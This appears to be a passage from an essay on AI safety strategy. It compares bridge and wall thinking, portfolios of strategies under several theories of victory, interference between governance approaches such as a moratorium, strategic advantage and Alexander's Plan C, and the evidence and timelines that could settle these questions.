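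A funder could test part of the claim cheaply by taking 100 old applications that contain a complete chain, removing one step from half of them, and giving all 100 to each of two groups of reviewers. The first group's form would have a single question about the theory of change, and the second group's would have separate questions about the programme, the people who must act, and the effect on the end state. If the second group noticed 40 of the 50 gaps and the first only 20, mixing the levels would be a cause of missed steps. If both groups noticed 40 and recommended the grants anyway, the funder would have to examine what it rewards reviewers for.

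## Whether every project needs a path to the end state

A reviewer who spots a missing step in an application still has to decide whether it counts against the project. Some people in AI safety think that work with no complete path to the end state will probably achieve nothing. Others think that funders who insisted on such a path would reject much of the most useful work, because nobody yet knows how the transition to advanced AI will go.

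### Bridges and walls

In *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, Jay Bailey, who has worked on standards for a collection of AI tests called Inspect Evals, explains the two attitudes by contrasting walls with bridges. Every brick improves a wall, whereas a bridge is not much use until it reaches the far side, though people can keep improving it afterwards.

Bailey's standards work is an example of wall thinking. Its theory of change is that a mature AI safety field will need solid safety standards like those in aviation and rocketry. Bailey accepts that this doesn't explain from beginning to end how standards help to save the world, but thinks it doesn't have to, as long as the work is broadly helpful.

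The example of bridge thinking is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for an international treaty. As Bailey understands it, MIRI asks for what it considers necessary rather than the most it thinks it can get. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give MIRI's reasoning in *The Problem*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods and understanding, but they think a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert it. If they are right, a rule that makes developers only slightly more careful would not prevent extinction.

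The same project can be worth very different amounts, as an example with invented numbers shows. An AI company has ten security weaknesses, and a project would repair one of them. There is a 50 per cent chance that thieves will try to steal the company's best model. Hurried thieves pick a weakness at random and give up if the company has repaired it, so each repair lowers the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. Patient thieves try all ten, so the chance of theft stays at 50 per cent until the company has repaired every weakness, when it drops to zero.

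| Chance that others make the other nine repairs | Value of one repair against hurried thieves | Value of one repair against patient thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 1% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 25 points |

So a small contribution can still be valuable when there is a threshold, but its value depends on what other people do. If they are likely to do their part, a single repair is worth more than it would be on a wall. The engineer who makes the repair needn't know about the other nine weaknesses, but somebody has to know that there are ten and find out who is working on each. One of Bailey's readers made a similar point, that building a higher wall around a velociraptor enclosure doesn't help until someone closes the gaps.

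Bailey added in the comments that the choice between the two views depends on how quickly the risk falls as people put in more effort, not on how high the risk is, provided it is high enough to worry about. How quickly it falls can change. Suppose small improvements in interpretability achieve almost nothing today, but very good tools would open up many easy ways to make models safer. Then the work is a bridge until the tools exist and a wall afterwards.

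Another reader, playing devil's advocate for the wall, compared AI safety with climate policy. Governments already have a binding climate treaty, the Paris Agreement, but it hasn't solved climate change. The reader thought the world could more easily spare someone who designs a part for a device that measures gases in ice cores than the head of the UN secretariat that organised the treaty. But without most of the people in jobs like the designer's, progress would nearly stop, and there might never have been a treaty. Nobody can tell in advance which of these jobs are dispensable, so the reader would fill as many as possible and use some common sense about priorities.

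This is a good answer to the view that negotiators produce treaties by themselves, but it is a weaker defence of walls. If progress stops when most of the ice-core workers leave, they were building a bridge together, and each person's work was useful because the others did theirs. Even a weak climate treaty also does some good, because damage grows with each fraction of a degree, whereas an AI treaty too weak to prevent a permanent loss of control might do no lasting good.

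### Research before there is a full story

Dmitry Vaintrob thinks nobody can supply the complete path that some people demand. His essay *Alignment is not all you need* replies to Adam Jones, who had spent weeks looking for plans that covered the whole problem and found none that were both clear and well publicised. Jones's survey for BlueDot lists proposals for parts of the problem, such as a 20-year global pause on superintelligence.

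Vaintrob objects to the search itself. He compares it to a fairy tale in which a woman despairs because an axe hanging in her cottage might one day fall on a son she doesn't have yet. He thinks people in AI safety often treat a problem as hopeless unless they can solve it perfectly in advance.

Vaintrob's main example is an experiment by Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, who asked people to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* by planning every move before making the first. They found it hard. Raemon presented this as a warning about alignment if humanity gets only one attempt. Vaintrob concluded instead that people should try to avoid situations where they have to solve a complex problem in one go. He would give up on futures in which researchers learn nothing new before the decisive moment.

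He also fears that anyone who writes a complete plan now will become too committed to the field's current understanding, which changes within months. He would rather researchers collect several rough pictures of the future, think about how each would fit with governments and industry, and above all learn more about AI. He expects some of what they learn to be useful in ways they can't yet predict.

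Vaintrob limits this argument by saying he isn't defending an "anything goes" attitude, and he thinks some AI safety research is too abstract to help in any realistic future. He still favours planning around things that are likely to stay true, such as how AI will interact with government. The limit is sensible but hard to apply, because he gives no test for when research is too abstract, which a funder with 200 proposals would need.

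In another post, Vaintrob gives physics as an example of a field that advanced without a full story. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists patched together a theory of the atom that everyone admitted didn't make sense, and Heisenberg used its numbers to build a better one. A commenter replied that physicists have almost unlimited data and can easily check a theory. The answer was that people who study AI models have even more data and can check theories even more easily. That is true of existing models, but nobody can run experiments on the transition to advanced AI. Vaintrob's argument is therefore stronger for interpretability than for work such as treaty design.

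Raemon agreed that real plans won't run from end to end, but still thought people should know how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem. Raemon plans the next round or two of work in detail, sketches the rest of the agenda as concretely as possible, and then imagines what would have to happen afterwards for the work to do any good.

Raemon also argued that work without a path can do harm. Researchers who experiment on today's models get quick, tempting feedback, but it is unclear how much of that feedback applies to superintelligent systems, and some of the work mainly makes AI more capable. The wall metaphor leaves out this danger, because adding a brick never makes a wall worse.

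In practice, the two writers would disagree about few projects. Neither wants a complete plan, and both want researchers to keep learning and change course. They differ over whether a researcher should have to imagine the steps that come after the research. The exercise takes a few hours and the answer will often be wrong, but doing it would have helped the organizers of the imaginary fellowship for model testers notice that no company intended to act on the graduates' warnings.

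### Work that helps under several theories of victory

Someone who can't choose between end states can still look for work that would help reach more than one of them. Katzke and Bullock, whose criteria for a theory of victory are hard for any single route to meet, judge an intervention by which theories of victory it supports and which it sets back. While no theory is clearly best, they prefer interventions that support several, because these tend to leave people with more options later. Their examples are raising public awareness of the risk and strengthening organisations that work on AI governance. If few or no such interventions exist, they would go "all in" on one theory or a small group of compatible ones.

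The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a comparison that makes the rule easier to use. In it, Delaney and colleagues describe nine strategic visions for getting through the transition. The visions differ in how much governments are involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the major powers deal with one another. BlueDot summarises the comparison in its course notes as a map with two axes, one from private to government control and one from centralised to distributed development. A single government project and a crowd of competing companies would therefore sit in opposite corners.

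IAPS rates each vision on feasibility and on the three severe risks of takeover, war and concentrated power. Red means high risk or low feasibility, green means the reverse, and yellow is in between. Separate ratings are useful because a vision can do well in one respect and badly in another. For example, it might be easier for a single government project to slow down for safety, but the project would also give a few people a great deal of power. The ratings are the team's subjective judgements, so they are best treated as a starting point for debate.

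Delaney and colleagues then ask which policy objectives are desirable under which visions. Cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all nine. No company, government or international body can carry out its strategy if thieves have copied the model. A larger American lead over China is desirable under fewer, because some visions depend on a balance of power. IAPS also identifies the factual questions whose answers make one vision more achievable than another, including how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states.

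Other lists of safe bets reflect the views of whoever draws them up. A low-regret policy is supposed to be one that people will be glad of however things turn out. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) includes extending the American lead over China, on the grounds that this buys time to manage the risks and gives the United States more leverage in negotiations. Someone who hopes for a stable balance between the two powers might well regret that policy.

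*AI Preparedness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), picks twenty policy options for Europe that should perform well in five possible futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. Unlike a theory of victory, which people try to bring about, the five futures are things that might happen to Europe. A policy could do well in all five and still not help someone who wants a permanent moratorium.

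Governments can also try to keep their options open. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise them to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build up their capacity to govern it. (This is Charlie Bullock of LawAI, not Katzke's co-author Justin Bullock.) Winter and Bullock argue that some policies would lower the risk without slowing innovation much. The approach depends on governments getting a later chance to use the capacity they have built.

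A weakness of Katzke and Bullock's rule is that it counts how many theories a project supports, but not how much it helps each one. Suppose the nine visions are equally likely to be the right one. A project that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success under every vision is worth 0.1 points. A project that adds 3 points under one vision and nothing under the other eight is worth 3 ÷ 9, or about 0.33 points, more than three times as much. Support from every camp also doesn't get a project past a threshold. All nine visions might call for better security, but if the thieves are patient, making only one of ten needed repairs still achieves nothing.

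### The case for a portfolio

A field can support narrow projects without relying on a single vision, as long as different people work on different ones. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026) argues for such a portfolio because the next few years could go in many directions. China might invade Taiwan, which would disrupt America's main source of new AI chips, and the American government might try to destroy the country's leading AI company. A treaty to pause AI might be a good option in some of these futures, but not if the United States and China are at war.

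The essay recommends mixing work that would be useful in many futures, such as stricter transparency rules for AI companies, with work that would be vital in some futures and irrelevant in others, such as methods for verifying a pause treaty. Its author doesn't claim that any of the strategies is safe, and expects that people will have to choose the least bad of several dangerous options.

The idea predates the current AI race. Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) defended MIRI's research, which was already controversial, on the grounds that it relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring. It also suggested that funders might discard the weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. A lottery would help prevent a funder's blind spot from affecting every grant.

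A portfolio protects people less if its strategies tend to fail together. Suppose there are three strategies, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. If no two would succeed in the same circumstances, the chance that at least one works is 90 per cent. If they are independent, it is about 66 per cent. If all three succeed or fail together, for example because each depends entirely on whether the American government is willing to listen, it is still 30 per cent.

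Dung and Mai (2025) raise this question about technical methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Since no alignment technique guarantees safety, researchers increasingly combine several and hope that one will work where another fails. *Foundational Beliefs* assumes that variety is enough, but ten organisations with different names and staff can still rely on the same assumption. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* sets a better standard, which is that each part of a plan should still work if a condition that another part depends on turns out to be false.

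A project in a portfolio doesn't have to explain the whole path to the end state. A team working on treaty verification can say that its results matter only if serious talks begin, and leave other teams to prepare for the case where they don't. But someone still has to look at all the teams together and check whether they all depend on the same government acting.

### What a divided field needs

Strategies for AI can interfere with one another, which an investor's shares don't usually do. Maas distinguishes three things that people tend to conflate when they complain that the field lacks direction. Strategic clarity means having a detailed account of the problem and a roadmap based on it. Strategic consensus means nearly everyone shares the same roadmap. Strategic coherence means one group's work won't catastrophically interfere with another's.

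Maas doubts that the field needs consensus. His introduction to the series, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, sets out to explore 15 perspectives. He thinks a mix of perspectives, each clear in its own terms, could be acceptable or even better than agreement, provided that the groups keep a minimum of coherence and have at least one account clear enough to act on.

A group that can't say which strategy it is helping may still do good work, but it should at least be able to say which strategies it might damage. This is a reasonable minimum for a field whose members disagree, and it is easier to meet than a requirement to describe a full path to the end state.

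Coherence is hard to achieve. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three approaches. Under cooperative development, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, whose AI systems then help protect everyone else. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to a commanding lead. The third approach is a global moratorium.

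A moratorium that only half succeeds can undermine both of the other strategies, strategic advantage and cooperative development. If the most careful developers obey it and the least careful don't, the careful ones lose the lead that strategic advantage requires and fall behind on the protective technology that cooperative development requires. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* concludes that a failed moratorium may be much worse than never having tried, which is a strong argument for bridge thinking in this case.

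The order in which people try the strategies matters too, since some are easier to abandon than others:

| Starting from | Switching to | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | Global moratorium | Fairly good, by making the rules for the most advanced models steadily stricter |
| Cooperative development | Strategic advantage | Possible |
| Strategic advantage | Either of the others | Poor, because the race destroys the trust that cooperation needs |
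| Global moratorium | Cooperative development | Fair, but chips may go on improving during the halt and cause a sudden jump when it ends |
| Global moratorium | Strategic advantage | Apparently none |

Partly for this reason, the analysis treats cooperative development as the default when there is enough time for it.

The sharpest recent dispute about interference concerns backup plans. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the options into two. His Plan A, which includes the AI Futures Project's plan of the same name, aims for a worldwide pause, ideally for decades. In his Plan C, no pause happens, and the companies that take alignment seriously use their lead over less careful rivals to work on safety with very advanced AI, then release the result at the last possible moment.

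Alexander wants people to work hardest on Plan A but be ready to carry out Plan C well. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies should stop at once and their alignment-minded employees should resign, whatever everyone else does. He complains that its supporters would give up the backup, Plan C, for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

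Some invented numbers illustrate his complaint. Suppose the chance of a pause is 10 per cent, a pause always succeeds, and Plan C works 20 per cent of the time if there is no pause. The total chance of success is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28 per cent. Suppose a wave of resignations then raises the chance of a pause to 11 per cent but weakens the careful companies, so that Plan C works only 15 per cent of the time. The total falls to about 24 per cent. To improve the total chance of success, the resignations would have to raise the chance of a pause to more than 15 per cent.

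Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is in effect the same as the openly domineering plans of people who simply want America to win. Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it first. His objection is partly moral, but it also suggests a practical problem with the calculation. If preparing for Plan C requires careful companies to race, the race may be one reason a pause has only a 10 per cent chance. With the same numbers, abandoning Plan C entirely would be the better choice if it raised that chance above 28 per cent.

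A talented engineer who joins Anthropic therefore helps Alexander's backup plan but, if Buterin is right, may hurt the pause. Nobody can tell whether the move helps overall without some view of how the two plans affect each other.

### Evidence that would settle it

People could test, at least for parts of the problem, whether risk falls gradually or only past a threshold. A company can hire testers to attack its systems after each repair and see whether they get in less often or just use another weakness. Alignment researchers can check whether a method that reduces deception in one generation of models still helps in the next. Wall thinking gains support if most methods keep some of their effect as models improve, while MIRI's view gains support if a method that nearly eliminated deception in one model does nothing for its more capable successor. Bridge thinkers can fairly reply that no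 such result proves anything about superintelligence, but a run of results in one direction should shift people's estimates.

The historical evidence from treaties is mixed. In the 1987 agreement on CFCs, which PauseAI cites as a precedent, governments promised to halve their use of the chemicals, and three years later they agreed to phase them out completely. The Paris Agreement has not yet had the same success. A useful study would compare many partial agreements to find out how often a weak first version led to a strong one, and how often it took away the pressure to do more.

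It is easier to observe whether strategies undermine one another. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by six weeks is a small test. If other companies postpone training runs, or governments take up Amodei's proposals, restraint by one company helps bring about a wider slowdown. If its rivals keep to their schedules and gain ground, Alexander has more reason to worry about wasting the lead. Groups could also ask each other what damage to expect before they act. For example, a campaign that plans to encourage resignations could ask supporters of the backup plan to write down what damage they expect and by when, and everyone could check a year later.

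The time left before transformative AI affects almost every argument here. With decades left, Vaintrob's researchers can fill in the map and Dafoe's investment in researchers can pay off. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* favours cooperative development if transformative AI is more than 20 years away. For timelines under five years, it leans towards strategic advantage if alignment is easy and a moratorium if alignment is very hard.

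*Foundational Beliefs* uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that gives artificial general intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and superintelligence the same chance by the end of 2030. If the forecast is right, research that delivers its results in December 2030 has an even chance of being too late for any decision about whether to build superintelligence. Short deadlines make slow, open-ended work harder to justify. But they also leave less time to find out which theory of victory is right, and that is a reason to favour work that nearly every theory of victory needs, such as cybersecurity.

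Forecasters can narrow this question by publishing dated predictions, such as the share of a leading company's research that AI will do by next summer, and scoring them when the date arrives. Research teams can help by stating when they expect to finish and the latest date on which their results could still change a decision, so that funders can compare the two.
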